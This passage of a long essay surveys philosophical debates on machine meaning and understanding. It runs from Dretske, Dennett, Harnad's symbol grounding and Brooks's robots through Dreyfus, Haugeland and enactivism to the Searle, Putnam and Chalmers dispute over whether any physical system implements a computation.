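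Dretske also came to rely on functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as holding that the states of computers are generally like Swampman's or like counterfeit money, which may match the real thing perfectly but has the wrong origin. But he thought learning could supply the right origin. If a state inside a rat happens to indicate that a light is on, and training makes that state control the rat's lever pressing *because* it indicates the light, then the state acquires the function of indicating the light and can fail at it. The encyclopedia notes that a machine could apparently qualify by learning in the same way. A factory copy of such a machine wouldn't be much like Swampman either, since the manufacturer reproduces the original's settings because they worked, whereas the lightning didn't produce Swampman because of anything about Davidson.

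### The drinks machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett agreed that functions give states their meaning, but he denied that functions are as definite as Millikan hoped. His example, from 1987, is an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A coin of the right size and weight puts the machine into a state he calls Q. A metal slug can also put it into Q, and the owner would call that an error. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same size and weight, and the machine works there without alteration. Before long everybody takes Q to mean that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and if an American quarter puts the machine into Q, that now counts as an error.

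Nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett says that what Q meant on the first day in Panama depends on why somebody put the machine there, and that there may be no exact moment when its meaning changed. Hardly anyone would object to this about a drinks machine, but he thinks the same holds for living things. If keepers moved some frogs to a zoo and fed them by flicking food pellets past them, the frogs' signal would eventually be for detecting pellets, though no one could say on which day that became true.

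Dennett extends this to people by imagining a woman who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. She has herself put into hibernation in a robot that must protect her for four hundred years. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and bargain with other robots, and it may develop projects that she never thought of. Searle would say that the robot's intentionality is only derived, since she had it built for her own purposes. But Dennett, drawing on the biologist Richard Dawkins, describes people as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's intentionality is derived because of its origin, then human intentionality is derived too.

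The woman understands what she wants the robot to do, but genes understand nothing, so people can't have got their meanings from genes in the way a map gets its meaning from a mapmaker. Dennett could welcome this, because it implies that meaning can arise from a process that had none to pass on. Searle could welcome it too, because lungs also come from natural selection and nobody says that their breathing is derived. I think the example weakens the idea that an artefact can *never* have meanings of its own more than it weakens the distinction between original and derived intentionality.

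Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it believes what it ought to, given its situation, and acts to get what it wants. He calls this taking the *intentional stance*. A person playing against a chess computer takes this stance when they expect it to save its queen, without knowing anything about its circuits. Crediting a lectern with a desire to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know. For the frog, "it thinks there's food" and "it thinks there's a fly" predict the same snap, and Dennett sees no further fact about which of the two it thinks.

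The intentional stance is a good account of how people deal with chess computers and why that is sensible, but it is too broad as an account of what it takes to mean something. Block's lookup table would be as easy to predict from the intentional stance as a Chinese speaker, though it would understand nothing. Dennett can correctly reply that no such table could exist, but that doesn't explain what the table would lack.

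### A dictionary for someone without a language

Most of the candidates so far have been links between a state and something outside. According to *conceptual role semantics*, a symbol's meaning is instead its place in a network of symbols, much as a bishop's role in chess is its place in the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer state that stands for kiwis because it is connected to states for "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to stored pictures of kiwis. "Flightless" in turn combines a symbol for negation with a symbol for flying.

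This theory suits computers, which are good at handling networks of connections. It does less to explain the frog's signal, which leads to a snap and little else. It also gives the wrong answer on Twin Earth, where "water" has the same connections in both Oscars' heads but refers to different liquids. And if *every* connection counts, two people who disagree about whether kiwis make good pets don't mean the same thing by "kiwi".

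Fodor noticed a more basic difficulty in the 1970s. A computer playing chess and a computer simulating the Six-Day War could in principle go through the same steps with the same symbols. The pattern of connections fits both, so it can't determine whether a given symbol is about a rook or a tank. In 1986 Ned Block, who was sympathetic to the theory, combined it with links to things outside the head. On his account, a symbol's role in the head explains how a person reasons, and the links explain what she is reasoning about.

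Harnad gave the difficulty its best-known form in 1990, when he asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters they look up leads only to more characters. An adult might conceivably succeed, as scholars have with dead languages, because she already has a language and knows what people tend to write about. But someone with no first language would keep looking up characters without ever learning what any of them meant. Harnad argued that a computer with nothing but symbols is in the same position. Its symbols may mean something to us, but *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that he wanted them to mean something to the system itself, unlike the words in a book, which mean nothing to the book. He called the problem of how this could happen the *symbol grounding problem*.

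Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses through two kinds of representation that aren't symbols. An *iconic representation* is a sort of internal copy of the pattern an object makes on the eye or another sense organ. By comparing two of these, a system can tell how alike two animals look. To tell that one of them is a horse, it needs a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from everything else the system has to deal with. Harnad expected neural networks to learn these features from examples. The symbol "horse" then names whatever has those features.

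Once a system has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it can define

$$\text{zebra} = \text{horse} \;\&\; \text{stripes}$$

and it will be able to pick out a zebra the first time it sees one. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the proposal, a basic stock of grounded symbols is enough to generate the rest of a language by combination. Harnad didn't want to do without arbitrary symbols and think in copies throughout. In *Language Writ Large* (2024) he argues that neither computation nor natural language would be possible if symbols had to resemble what they stand for. It is certainly hard to imagine what a picture of "unless" would look like.

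The zebra is a convenient example because stripes and horses are both easy to see. Combining visible features seems less likely to produce "promise" or "Tuesday". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that Harnad's proposal fails to solve his own problem, and the frog example suggests a possible reason, which applies even to "horse". A detector for horsy features will respond to a good enough model horse. To count this as an error, we need some reason to say that the detector is for horses and not for anything with those features.

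Harnad had part of an answer, because his learner finds out about its mistakes. Someone who sorts mushrooms badly gets ill. But then the consequences of the sorting help to settle what the category is, so the connection to the senses doesn't settle it alone. Harnad's theory looks strongest with something like Dretske's learned functions added. He came to think that even a grounded robot might lack the *feeling* of understanding, which raises the separate question of consciousness. People still raise the grounding problem against new systems, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) discusses it as a current worry about language models.

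### One symbol in two machines

Suppose that a computer in a sealed room and a robot in a kitchen both use the symbol HAMBURGER. The computer runs Schank's program. The robot has learned by trial and error to find hamburgers and bring them to customers, and it uses the symbol in doing so. The theories give different verdicts on whether the symbol is about hamburgers in its own right:

| What makes a symbol about hamburgers | Sealed computer | Kitchen robot |
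|---|---|---|
| A learned function of indicating them (Dretske) | No, it has learned nothing from them | Yes, if the symbol guides the robot because it indicates hamburgers |
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | No, hamburgers don't cause it | Yes, if its false alarms depend on its response to real hamburgers |
| A history of successful use (Millikan) | Only a function that its makers gave it | Yes, if training kept the symbol because it helped with hamburgers |
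| Conceptual role | To some extent, though a restaurant script is a thin network | To a greater extent, with links to sight and movement |
| Success of the intentional stance (Dennett) | Barely, since there is little behaviour to predict | Yes |
| Grounding in the senses (Harnad) | No | Yes, if the robot can sort hamburgers from other things |

In principle, all of these theories allow a machine's symbols to be about something, because none of them requires neurons. Searle's answer to the robot reply doesn't refute them. A symbol can have the function of indicating hamburgers even if the man inside the robot doesn't know it does, just as a form can have a purpose unknown to the clerk who files it. Searle would say that such a function is still not the kind of meaning his own thoughts about hamburgers have. He may be right, but he needs an argument about what that kind of meaning involves,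 and he increasingly gave one in terms of consciousness.

Most of these theories give little reason to think that a sealed computer's symbols are about anything, so externalists can agree with Searle that Schank's program doesn't understand its stories while rejecting his reason. For them, the program's symbols fail to be about hamburgers because hamburgers have played no part in what the computer does, not because it is a computer.

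The robot's success does not show that it understands much, either. A supermarket scanner that learned to recognise packets of hamburgers might pass some of the same tests. The philosopher Georges Rey therefore asked for more than well-connected symbols. The "modest mind" he sketched perceives things, draws conclusions, makes decisions based on its goals and translates between a public language and its own internal one. He argued that to explain what such a system does, we would need to attribute to it the same states we attribute to a Chinese speaker.

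John Haugeland went further, holding that real intelligence and meaning presuppose "the capacity for a kind of commitment in how one lives". This is close to Heidegger's idea that a person's own existence is at issue for her. The kitchen robot, like the vacuum cleaner with a flat battery, has nothing at stake. That might mean its symbols aren't about hamburgers, or only that the robot doesn't care about hamburgers.

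## Robots without internal models and Dreyfus's verdict on them, 1986–2012

By the mid-1980s some of the people who had built symbolic programs accepted much of what Dreyfus had written about such programs. The best known was Terry Winograd, who had written SHRDLU. At Stanford he began working with Fernando Flores, a former minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile who had spent three years in prison after the 1973 coup. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Winograd and Flores (1986) described much of philosophy as an attempt to work out how the mental and the physical are related. They agreed with Heidegger that this was the wrong place to start.

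*Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* (2017) quotes Winograd and Flores's central claim that theories about computers rest on a misinterpretation of human thought and language. Programs designed on this basis treat knowledge as a stock of facts and conversation as a way of transferring them. But a colleague who says "You'll have the report by Friday" is also making a promise that others can hold her to. Winograd and Flores argued that understanding language involves making commitments like this one. They thought a computer couldn't do that, although it could pass on its users' commitments.

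Winograd turned from trying to make computers understand language to designing tools for people, who already understand it. *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) describes one of these tools, an office messaging program called The Coordinator. Users labelled their messages as requests, offers or promises. The program kept track of who had agreed to do what for whom, so it could remind someone that a report was due on Friday even though it contained no information about what a report is.

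A company can make promises, although it has no body or feelings, because its customers and the courts hold it to them. So whether a computer can make a promise may depend partly on how people treat it. But a company acts through people who understand what they are promising, and a computer may have nobody like that inside it.

### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, rejected the old methods by a different route. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, notes that Brooks denied any influence from Heidegger but credited Dreyfus with seeing how much people's dealings with the world depend on their bodies.

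Earlier robots typically built a description of the room from camera pictures, used it to plan a route, and then set off. If somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the description was wrong. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, proposed that robots keep checking their sensors instead. In his view "the world is its own best model", because it contains every detail and is never out of date.

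His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers of control. In the bottom layer, each sonar echo counted as a push away from whatever had produced it, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. In symbols, the total push was

$$\mathbf{F} = -\sum_i \frac{\mathbf{u}_i}{d_i^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to an obstacle and $\mathbf{u}_i$ is an arrow of length one pointing towards it. An obstacle half a metre away therefore pushed four times as hard as one a metre away. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, and then scurried off.

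The second layer chose a random direction about every ten seconds and added it to the push, so that Allen wandered without hitting anything. The third looked for distant places and steered towards them. Brooks called this design the *subsumption architecture*. A higher layer can override a lower one, but the lower one keeps running, and each layer links sensing to action by itself.

A later robot, Herbert, went into people's offices and took empty drinks cans from their desks. Nothing in Herbert recorded that a can was ready to pick up. One part used a laser to find things shaped like cans and lined the robot up with them. The arm began to move when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also give Herbert a can.

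The historical review *Intelligence without Representation* quotes a passage in which Brooks says that he allowed for partial models of the world, and calls invalid the common criticism that he wanted none at all. His group's robot Toto had a map in which each landmark was an active unit linked to the units for its neighbours. When someone pressed a button for a destination, activity spread from the unit for that destination and guided the robot there. Robot vacuum cleaners later came to use maps too. Brooks co-founded the company that launched the Roomba in 2002. Early models covered a floor by spiralling and bouncing off the furniture, but from 2015 some of them built maps.

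Brooks also argued from evolution. By his dates, it took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, whereas people have had writing for less than 5,000 years. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move around and keep itself alive. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion well before any robot could reliably clear a table, which fits his view of what is difficult. But Deep Blue couldn't move around, so its success counts against his view that moving has to come first.

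### The bee I am attacking

In March 1986 some graduate students at MIT's AI laboratory invited Dreyfus to give a talk, which he called "Why AI Researchers Should Study *Being and Time*". He says the discussion afterwards led to Pengi, a program that plays a video game. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) say the program's behaviour looks planned although it has no explicit model of the world.

In the game Pengo, the player controls a penguin among ice cubes and hostile bees. A bee that gets close enough stings the penguin to death. Bees and penguins can both kick an ice cube, which slides and kills any bee or penguin it hits.

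Pengi tracked whatever was currently playing a certain role, such as the-bee-I-am-attacking, whereas a conventional program would give every bee a name, such as BEE-34, and record its location. If Pengi switched its attack from one bee to another, the second bee took over the role, and everything Pengi could do about the first applied to the second as well. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, calls this *deictic representation*, from the Greek for pointing, and names Heidegger's analysis of the everyday world as an influence on it.

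Agre thought people often keep track of things this way. He was once reading a newspaper at an outdoor café and put his coffee mug on it to hold it down. Later he lifted the mug to drink, and the newspaper blew away. The mug had been both the-cup-I-am-drinking-from and his paperweight, and he hadn't connected the two.

Pengi's best trick dealt with a bee that wasn't in line with any ice cube. Pengi kicked one cube so that it stopped against another, in line with the bee, then moved the penguin behind the first cube and kicked it again. Pengi stored no plan for this, although the two kicks look planned. It made the second kick because a cube was now in line with a bee, and would have done the same however the cube had got there. If another bee turned up between the kicks, Pengi did something else.

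Pengi's decision-making part consisted of logic gates and had no memory, although its visual part could keep markers on a few things of interest. Agre reported that Pengi played slightly better than he did and won from time to time.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, used the same methods in a program called Blockhead, which copies a stack of lettered blocks. He ran it on 45 blocks, which can be arranged in $45! \approx 10^{56}$ ways, far too many for a programmer to write a rule for each. Blockhead made its decisions with only 152 logic gates. To dig out a buried block, it moved a marker up to the top of the pile, put the top block on the table, and repeated this until the buried block was clear. It never registered which blocks were in the way, since that made no difference. Chapman concluded that programs often face an explosion of possibilities because they record too much.

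This is a good answer to part of the relevance problem, but it works because Chapman knew beforehand what would matter. He conceded that Pengi could play only one game, didn't improve with practice and couldn't cope with some new situations. He thought that an ability to learn might solve all three problems. Agre wrote that Pengi interacts continually with its world but "is not truly in the world", since it is fixed in front of a screen and never has anything behind it.

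### Dreyfus's verdict on Brooks and Agre

Dreyfus judged each of these systems by whether it could cope when something new became relevant. Brooks's robots could not, because they responded only to the fixed features their sensors picked up, and Dreyfus compared them to ants.

Dreyfus was more impressed by Agre, who he thought had understood one point in Heidegger better than he had. In 1986 Dreyfus took the ready-to-hand to be a class of things, namely equipment. Agre saw that someone absorbed in a task responds to what there is to *do*. A person hurrying out of a room simply goes out, without first perceiving a door and working out its use. Yet Agre and Chapman had decided in advance what roles the game contained and how Pengi should respond to each. Dreyfus thought that a person senses whether her response is making the situation better or worse, and that this changes how the next situation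 looks to her, but nothing like this happened in Pengi.

Dreyfus concluded that Brooks and Agre had avoided the relevance problem rather than solved it. He was right, but some animals live well enough by avoiding it too. A frog that snaps at small moving things has no way of finding out that something else matters, and it usually gets enough to eat. The criticism is serious only for someone who claims that extending the same approach would lead to human intelligence.

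In the 1990s Brooks and Dennett worked on Cog, a humanoid robot meant to talk, coordinate its eyes and hands, and protect itself. According to Dreyfus, Cog reached none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him the project had made progress on all of them, though more slowly than expected, and blamed a lack of graduate students. Dreyfus replied that the students wouldn't have left if it had been going well. He saw the project as another case of climbing a tree to reach the moon, which Bar-Hillel had called the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus devoted an article to the history of this fallacy in 2012.

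### What the rabbit smells

Merleau-Ponty had suggested that people are always moving towards a better grip on their surroundings. A visitor to a gallery steps back from a large painting until it looks right, without knowing the right distance beforehand. Dreyfus wanted to know how a brain could produce this behaviour without consulting a description of the goal. He found an answer in the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who recorded electrical activity in the brains of alert, moving rabbits.

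On Freeman's account, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food, such as a carrot. Eating it strengthens the connections between neurons that were active together in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose. When the rabbit is hungry again and meets a similar smell, the whole bulb settles into a characteristic pattern of activity. Freeman reported that every neuron in the bulb takes part, not just a few that detect carrots.

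He described such a pattern as an *attractor*, a state that a system tends towards from many different starting points. A much simpler example than Freeman's is a quantity $x$ that changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3.$$

If $x$ starts above 0, it ends up at 1, and if it starts below 0, at −1. The numbers 1 and −1 are attractors, and the range of starting points that leads to each is its *basin of attraction*. In the same way, many slightly different carrot smells lead to the same pattern in the bulb. The smell only selects the pattern, whose form depends on what such smells have meant to this rabbit.

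When a rabbit learns a new smell, the patterns for all the old smells shift a little, whereas adding an item to a computer's memory normally leaves the others unchanged. Dreyfus considered this the most important finding because it meant that the rabbit has no store of separate facts to search for the relevant ones, and that its whole past has instead changed how things smell to it now.

Dreyfus gave the example of a teacher who ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom but opens a window when it gets too warm. If the teacher writes "open windows" on the board, he doesn't have to check whether any windows have opened. Experience has taught him what to respond to, and he treats everything else as unchanged. To explain how people switch from one task to another, Dreyfus suggested that situations which mattered in the past keep pulling at them from the margins of attention, perhaps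 because other attractors influence the current one. He thought even the problem of the racehorse with an allergy to goldenrod was now less mysterious.

This last step is the weakest. Someone who sees goldenrod by the racetrack, remembers that the horse is allergic to it and changes her bet may never have encountered that combination before. Freeman's rabbits learned what smells meant by sniffing them and finding out what followed, which differs greatly from putting two facts together for the first time. Dreyfus himself wrote that time would tell whether the model was on the right track.

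Dreyfus also thought that the model needed an addition, which he took from computer science. In *temporal-difference learning*, a system keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the reward it can expect from each situation $s$. When it moves to a new situation $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, it corrects the old estimate using the error

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s),$$

if we ignore the smaller weight that most versions give to later rewards. Suppose the estimate is 10 as the rabbit approaches a carrot, and drops to 2 when the carrot turns out to be out of reach. The error is then −8. Dreyfus suggested that a drop like this could make the bulb switch to another pattern, so that the rabbit tries dragging the carrot instead of eating it where it is.

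A digital computer can carry out this procedure, and Freeman ran his own model on one. So by 2007 Dreyfus was objecting to programs that look things up in a store of representations, not to computers as such. Whether the rabbit's brain does without representations depends on what counts as a representation. On Dretske's theory, the pattern for carrots could count as one, since it gets its role through learning. Dreyfus used the word more narrowly, for something internal that a system uses in place of the world.

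### Wheeler's defence of representations

Dreyfus's paper reviewed *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005) by the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who thought that a Heideggerian science of the mind was already emerging. Wheeler argued that the success of a research programme based on Heidegger's ideas would vindicate him, but that the failures of symbolic AI never could.

Wheeler kept representations, but only of a limited kind. An *action-oriented representation* contains just what the present action requires, from the agent's point of view. It might be "something on the left, so turn right" rather than "a chair three metres from the north wall". One of his examples was a robot with an eye like an insect's. It made a quick sketch of the obstacles around it, used the sketch to steer and then discarded it.

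Dreyfus thought this brought back the old problem. If a system has many representations, something must determine which is relevant now, even if they are all about actions. He was also unimpressed by Wheeler's use of the *extended mind*, the proposal by Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory. A belief written in a notebook is still a representation, he argued, and Heidegger's point was that people are involved with the world before they represent it.

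In a reply published in 2008, Wheeler divided the relevance problem in two. Within a single context, he thought, a mechanism can be so specialised that the question of relevance never comes up. For example, a female cricket finds a mate by turning towards his song. Her ears are tuned to its pitch and her nervous system to its rhythm, so the mechanism works properly only when a male of her species is singing, and she doesn't need to work out that the song is relevant. To explain how animals move between contexts, Wheeler relied on continuous mutual influence between many parts of the brain and body, much as Dreyfus had relied on Freeman, but neither had a machine that could move between contexts in this way.

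Dreyfus's objection works against a large store of representations that a system has to search, but not against a model that a robot builds from its sensors and discards a moment later. People also act on things they can't currently perceive. A carpenter who goes next door for the nails she left there yesterday can't see them, so something in her must guide her to them instead. It needn't be a sentence or a list of facts, but it is hard to see why it wouldn't be a representation of some kind.

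### A body like ours

At the end of his paper, Dreyfus says that even a perfect model of the brain would not be enough for a program to act intelligently in our world. The program would also need a model of a body very much like ours, with similar desires, pleasures and pains, because what people find significant depends on their needs, their size and how they move, as well as on their culture. He says that computers containing such models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

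Dreyfus's claim is a practical one, that nobody will manage to build a model of a body. He doesn't say that such a model would be the wrong kind of thing. He also assumes that someone would have to give the computer a detailed description of human needs, which is odd because he praises at length a brain that learns from experience. Perhaps a machine could learn what matters to people by dealing with them. Dreyfus could answer that children learn this partly because they already get hungry, tired and lonely.

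Even if Dreyfus is right, his condition is about intelligence in *our* world. Freeman's rabbit has no human needs and copes well as a rabbit, so by his own example intelligence doesn't require a human body. A machine with quite different needs might act intelligently in its own surroundings but not in ours. It might not need a physical body either. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in the real world, and that operating systems and databases can also serve as environments. A program that manages files while people are using them, like a robot, has to deal with changes it didn't make.

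Dreyfus's condition matters more for a machine that is supposed to teach children or comfort the sick, because such a machine would have to notice what is important to them. But it is unclear how similar to us the machine would have to be. A midwife who has never given birth can know very well what a woman in labour needs, and people who have never been able to walk understand stories about running.

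### Computers that don't give a damn

John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". This can sound like a complaint that they have no feelings, but his later work contains an argument for it, which goes roughly like this:

1. To understand something, a person must hold her judgements to a standard of getting it right.
2. Doing that takes commitment. She has to look out for mistakes and correct them even when it is costly, and be prepared to give up a whole way of seeing things if it keeps failing.
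3. Nobody can be committed in this way unless something is at stake for them.
4. Nothing is at stake for a computer.
5. Therefore computers don't understand anything.

Haugeland often used chess as an example. If a player sees a rook move diagonally, she looks again, suspects a slip or a trick, and insists on putting the rook back, rather than just recording a surprising move. If the pieces keep moving illegally whatever she does, she eventually has to conclude that this isn't chess.

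The chess player treats her own mistake as a mistake, so nobody else has to supply the standard, whereas a frog that snaps at a pellet has no view on whether it has made one.

A chess program also rejects illegal moves, and some programs check their own results and correct them. If commitment means only that, computers can have it. Haugeland would say that the program only does what its programmers insisted on, and that it doesn't matter to the program whether the game is really chess. But then commitment includes caring, and he needs to show that someone who checked everything without caring would understand nothing.

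The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who felt little emotion after damage to the front of the brain. They could do well on intelligence tests and talk sensibly about moral problems, but one of them spent almost half an hour weighing two dates for his next appointment. So caring seems to help people settle what is relevant, as Dreyfus would expect. Yet these patients still understood what people said to them. A defender of Haugeland can reply that they hadn't stopped caring completely and had learned to speak when they still cared in the ordinary way.

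The third premise is more plausible if the stakes needn't involve survival. A retired mathematician may spend a month checking a proof that will bring her neither money nor fame. Haugeland could say that her life as a mathematician is at stake, since it would mean little if she didn't mind whether her proofs were correct. But on this reading the fourth premise needs more support than the fact that computers don't get hungry. One would have to show that a computer can't have a way of life that it could succeed or fail at. Pengi surely couldn't have one, but the argument gives no reason to think the same must be true of every machine.

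### Staying alive

Enactivists explain what is at stake in biological terms. They start from an idea that Maturana developed with Francisco Varela in the 1970s. The chemicals in a living cell make the membrane that holds them together. Maturana and Varela called this kind of self-production *autopoiesis*. If it stops, the cell falls apart, whereas a stone doesn't have to do anything to remain a stone.

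The philosopher Evan Thompson argues in *Mind in Life* (2007) that meaning begins with living things. Some bacteria, for example, swim towards higher concentrations of sugar. Sugar would still be a molecule if nothing ate it, but it is *food* only because organisms need it to survive. Enactivists call this way of giving things meaning *sense-making*, and hold that only a self-maintaining being is capable of it.

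Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone doesn't explain why things can be better or worse for an organism, since a cell either keeps itself going or doesn't. He added *adaptivity*, the ability to register that one is nearing breakdown and act in time to prevent it. A candle flame helps keep itself going by melting the wax it burns, but it does nothing when the wax runs low.

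Di Paolo had earlier tried to capture some of this in a simulated robot that steered towards lights. Its artificial neurons changed their connections whenever their activity went outside a certain range. When he swapped the robot's left and right light sensors, it at first moved away from the lights. After a long period, its connections changed enough that it approached them again, although nothing had prepared it for the swap. Di Paolo didn't claim that the lights meant anything to the robot, because he had set the range himself and nothing would have happened to the robot if its neurons had stayed outside that range.

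Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned these ideas into requirements for AI in 2009. They argued that things can matter to a robot only if it produces and maintains itself as a distinct system, and regulates its interactions with its surroundings to keep itself in existence. A body with sensors and motors, which Brooks had given his robots, isn't enough. A battery gauge with a threshold an engineer chose doesn't meet these requirements, but an artificial cell might, so enactivism doesn't rule out that things could matter to some artefacts.

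Enactivism explains well why sugar matters to a bacterium, but it explains too little about understanding. A bacterium can't understand a story about a restaurant, so most of what Searle and Schank disagreed about would still need explaining. Survival is also the wrong standard for judging many beliefs. A patient who overestimates her chances of recovery may live longer because of it, but she is still mistaken. Haugeland's chess player is committed to getting things right whether or not it benefits her, and Haugeland was willing to deny that animals have this commitment. So enactivists and Haugeland agree that computers lack something essential but disagree about whether a dog has it.

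The theory may also rule out beings that do understand. Suppose a drug made a woman's body permanently safe from hunger, illness and injury, so that it no longer had to do anything to keep itself going. She would presumably still understand the newspaper and care about her children. An enactivist could say that her concerns date from when she was vulnerable and persist like a habit. But then a being would need only the concerns themselves, and enactivists would have to show that they can't arise without vulnerability.

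## Whether a simulated mind could be a mind, 1990–2026

In the Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that computers manipulate symbols and denied only that the symbols mean anything to them. By 1990 he thought he had conceded too much. In his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argued that nothing is a symbol unless somebody treats it as one. He developed the argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

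### The wall that runs WordStar

An engineer may decide that 4 volts in a circuit counts as a 1 and 7 volts as a 0. She could just as well do the reverse, or use water pipes instead of wires. Ned Block described logic gates that use cats, mice and cheese. A physicist examining these devices would find voltages, water levels and cats, but no ones or zeros. Searle concluded that syntax is something people assign to objects, not a physical feature like mass.

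If that is all it takes to be a computer, everything is one. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the structure of the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain is supposed to run.

Searle compared computers to chairs. A rock with exactly the shape of a chair functions as a chair only if somebody sits on it or regards it as a seat, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it. So in his view "the brain is a digital computer" isn't even false, because nobody has given it a clear sense.

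This affects psychology as well as strong AI. Many scientists say that the visual system computes an object's shape from its shading. Searle pointed out that we can also calculate how far a nail will go into a board from the force of the blow and the density of the wood, and nobody thinks the nail does the calculation. He also noted that he had typed his speech on a machine that simulated a typewriter, which didn't show that typewriters work by running word processors.

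According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Georges Rey objected that Searle moves too quickly from the claim that physics doesn't define a property to the conclusion that the property depends on an observer. Physics doesn't define "predator", but a fox is a predator even if nobody is watching. But a proper answer to Searle also has to explain what it takes for a physical object to run a program, and why the wall doesn't run one.

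### Putnam's rock

Putnam, who had helped invent functionalism, had already published a more exact version of the problem in 1988. Chalmers (1996) goes through Putnam's proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B.

He considers an ordinary object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. The radiation and gravity that reach it keep changing, so it is never in the same total state twice. He calls the states it passes through in those seven minutes $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_7$. He then defines "A" as being in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and "B" as being in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$. Under these definitions, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

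The same method works for any automaton of this type. If running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds. Putnam concluded that computation can't be the foundation of a theory of mind.

Grouping $s_1$ and $s_5$ together looks like cheating, since nobody would do it except to get the desired result. But Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because it is hard to say objectively which groupings are natural.

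### Two lamps

His own answer is easier to follow with a small machine, which consists of two lamps and a clock. At each tick, the left lamp copies what the right lamp was doing, and the right lamp comes on if exactly one of the two was on. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, the rules are

$$L' = R, \qquad R' = L \oplus R,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

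| Left and right lamp now | Left and right lamp next |
|---|---|
| off, on | on, on |
| on, on | on, off |
| on, off | off, on |
| off, off | off, off |

If the machine starts with only the right lamp on, it cycles through the first three rows forever. Putnam's method matches the wall's states to this run. The wall's state in the first minute counts as "off, on", in the second as "on, on", and in the third as "on, off", and then the series repeats.

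Chalmers objects that a system runs a program only if it would also do the right thing in circumstances that don't arise. If somebody had slammed a door in the second minute, the wall's molecules would have ended up in a state that Putnam's method doesn't assign to anything. The last row of the table never came up, so nothing in the wall corresponds to it. Something in the real machine does correspond to that row, since the lamps stay off if someone turns them both off.

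Chalmers admits that a defender of Putnam can answer this objection. Suppose an object contains a clock that ticks reliably and a dial that stays where someone sets it. With the dial at 1, successive ticks stand for the first three rows in turn. With the dial at 2, every tick stands for "off, off". All four rows now hold, including the one that never comes up. A clock with a dial therefore runs every automaton that has no input, and Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

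His solution is to require that the left and right lamps correspond to separate patches of the wall, and that the rules hold for every combination of their states. Suppose the left patch counts as off, on and on in the first three minutes, and the right patch as on, on and off. Now imagine the left patch as it was in minute one next to the right patch as it was in minute three. Both count as off, so both should stay off. But if the left patch just carries on as before, it moves into its minute-two state, which counts as on. The wall fails because the left patch's next state doesn't depend on the right patch's state as the rules require.

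Even with two lamps, a random set of transitions has only a one in $4^4 = 256$ chance of matching the table. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) considers a machine with 1,000 parts that can each be in ten states. He puts the chance that an arbitrary object satisfies the machine's rules at less than one in $(10^{1000})^{10^{1000}}$.

The remaining loophole in Chalmers's test is that a system could pass if every part kept a complete record of all the other parts. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step and reach about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times its original size after 100 steps. Such a system could not exist for long, but Chalmers thinks it shouldn't pass even in principle, and he leaves open how to exclude it.

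### What is left of the second argument?

Searle had expected such a reply. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation, requiring causal relations between a program's states, would probably exclude the wall. But he thought this would make no difference, because a physical state would still have a computational role only if somebody assigned it one.

But the stricter definition doesn't involve symbols or anyone to interpret them. Whether the left lamp's next state depends on the right lamp is as much a matter of fact as whether a heart pumps blood. Someone who wants to keep the word "computation" for devices with users can call this pattern of dependence "causal organisation" instead, and strong AI becomes the claim that anything with the right causal organisation understands. Searle's second argument doesn't apply to that claim. He allowed for a reply of this kind when he wrote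 in The New York Review of Books that the question whether brains are intrinsically digital computers might still be given a clear meaning.

Searle's older objection, that the lamps don't *mean* anything, still holds. They could represent votes or the weather. Chalmers deliberately leaves meaning out of his definition, and thinks both meaning and computation have to come from causes.

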